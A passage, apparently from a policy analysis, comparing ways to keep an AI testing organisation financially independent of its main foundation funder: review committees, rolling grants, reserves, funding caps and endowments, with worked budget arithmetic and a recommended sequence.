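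| Separate review committee, as at HEI | Outsiders check whether reports are too soft | $1.9M a year for every $6M of testing, at HEI's rate |
| Rolling five-year grant | At least four years' warning if the foundation leaves | Foundation commits $35M at the start |
| Reserve equal to the foundation's annual grant | One year's warning | $7M, or seven years of saving $1M |
| 50% cap, met by shrinking | Foundation gives $3M | Budget falls to $6M |
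| 50% cap, met by growing | Foundation still gives $7M | $4M a year from new donors |
| Endowment paying out 5% a year | Foundation can't end support | $140M from the foundation, once |
| No money from owners of AI shares | Removes the donor's financial interest | Up to $7M a year |

The two ways of meeting the cap look alike in a list of donors, but they protect the evaluator very differently. In general,

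largest allowed budget = income from other donors / (1 − cap).

With $3 million from other donors and a 50% cap on the foundation's share, the evaluator's budget can be at most $6 million. If the foundation then leaves, the evaluator has $3 million, the same as it would have had without the cap. It has cut its work by 40% without becoming more financially secure, though a director with fewer jobs at stake may feel freer to publish. If the evaluator instead meets the cap by raising $4 million from new donors, it will have $7 million left when the foundation leaves.

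The foundation should start with the publishing contract, because it is cheap and the foundation can agree to it in a week. The rolling grant should come next. Each year the foundation decides whether to add another year at the end, so if a report offends it, the evaluator still has four years of funding. This means the foundation cannot move its money quickly if the evaluator does poor work or another problem becomes more urgent. It could keep the right to end the grant early if the evaluator commits fraud or fails an outside audit, as long as someone else decides whether that has happened.

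Four years is also enough time to meet the cap by growing. If the director raises an extra $1 million a year from donors who don't depend on the foundation, she will reach $7 million by the fourth year, and the foundation's share will be half. New donors may be hard to find if the foundation already funds most of the field. The review committee can wait until the budget is larger, since at HEI's rate it would take almost a fifth of the current budget. In the meantime, the evaluator could pay two outside scientists to publish a critique of each major report.
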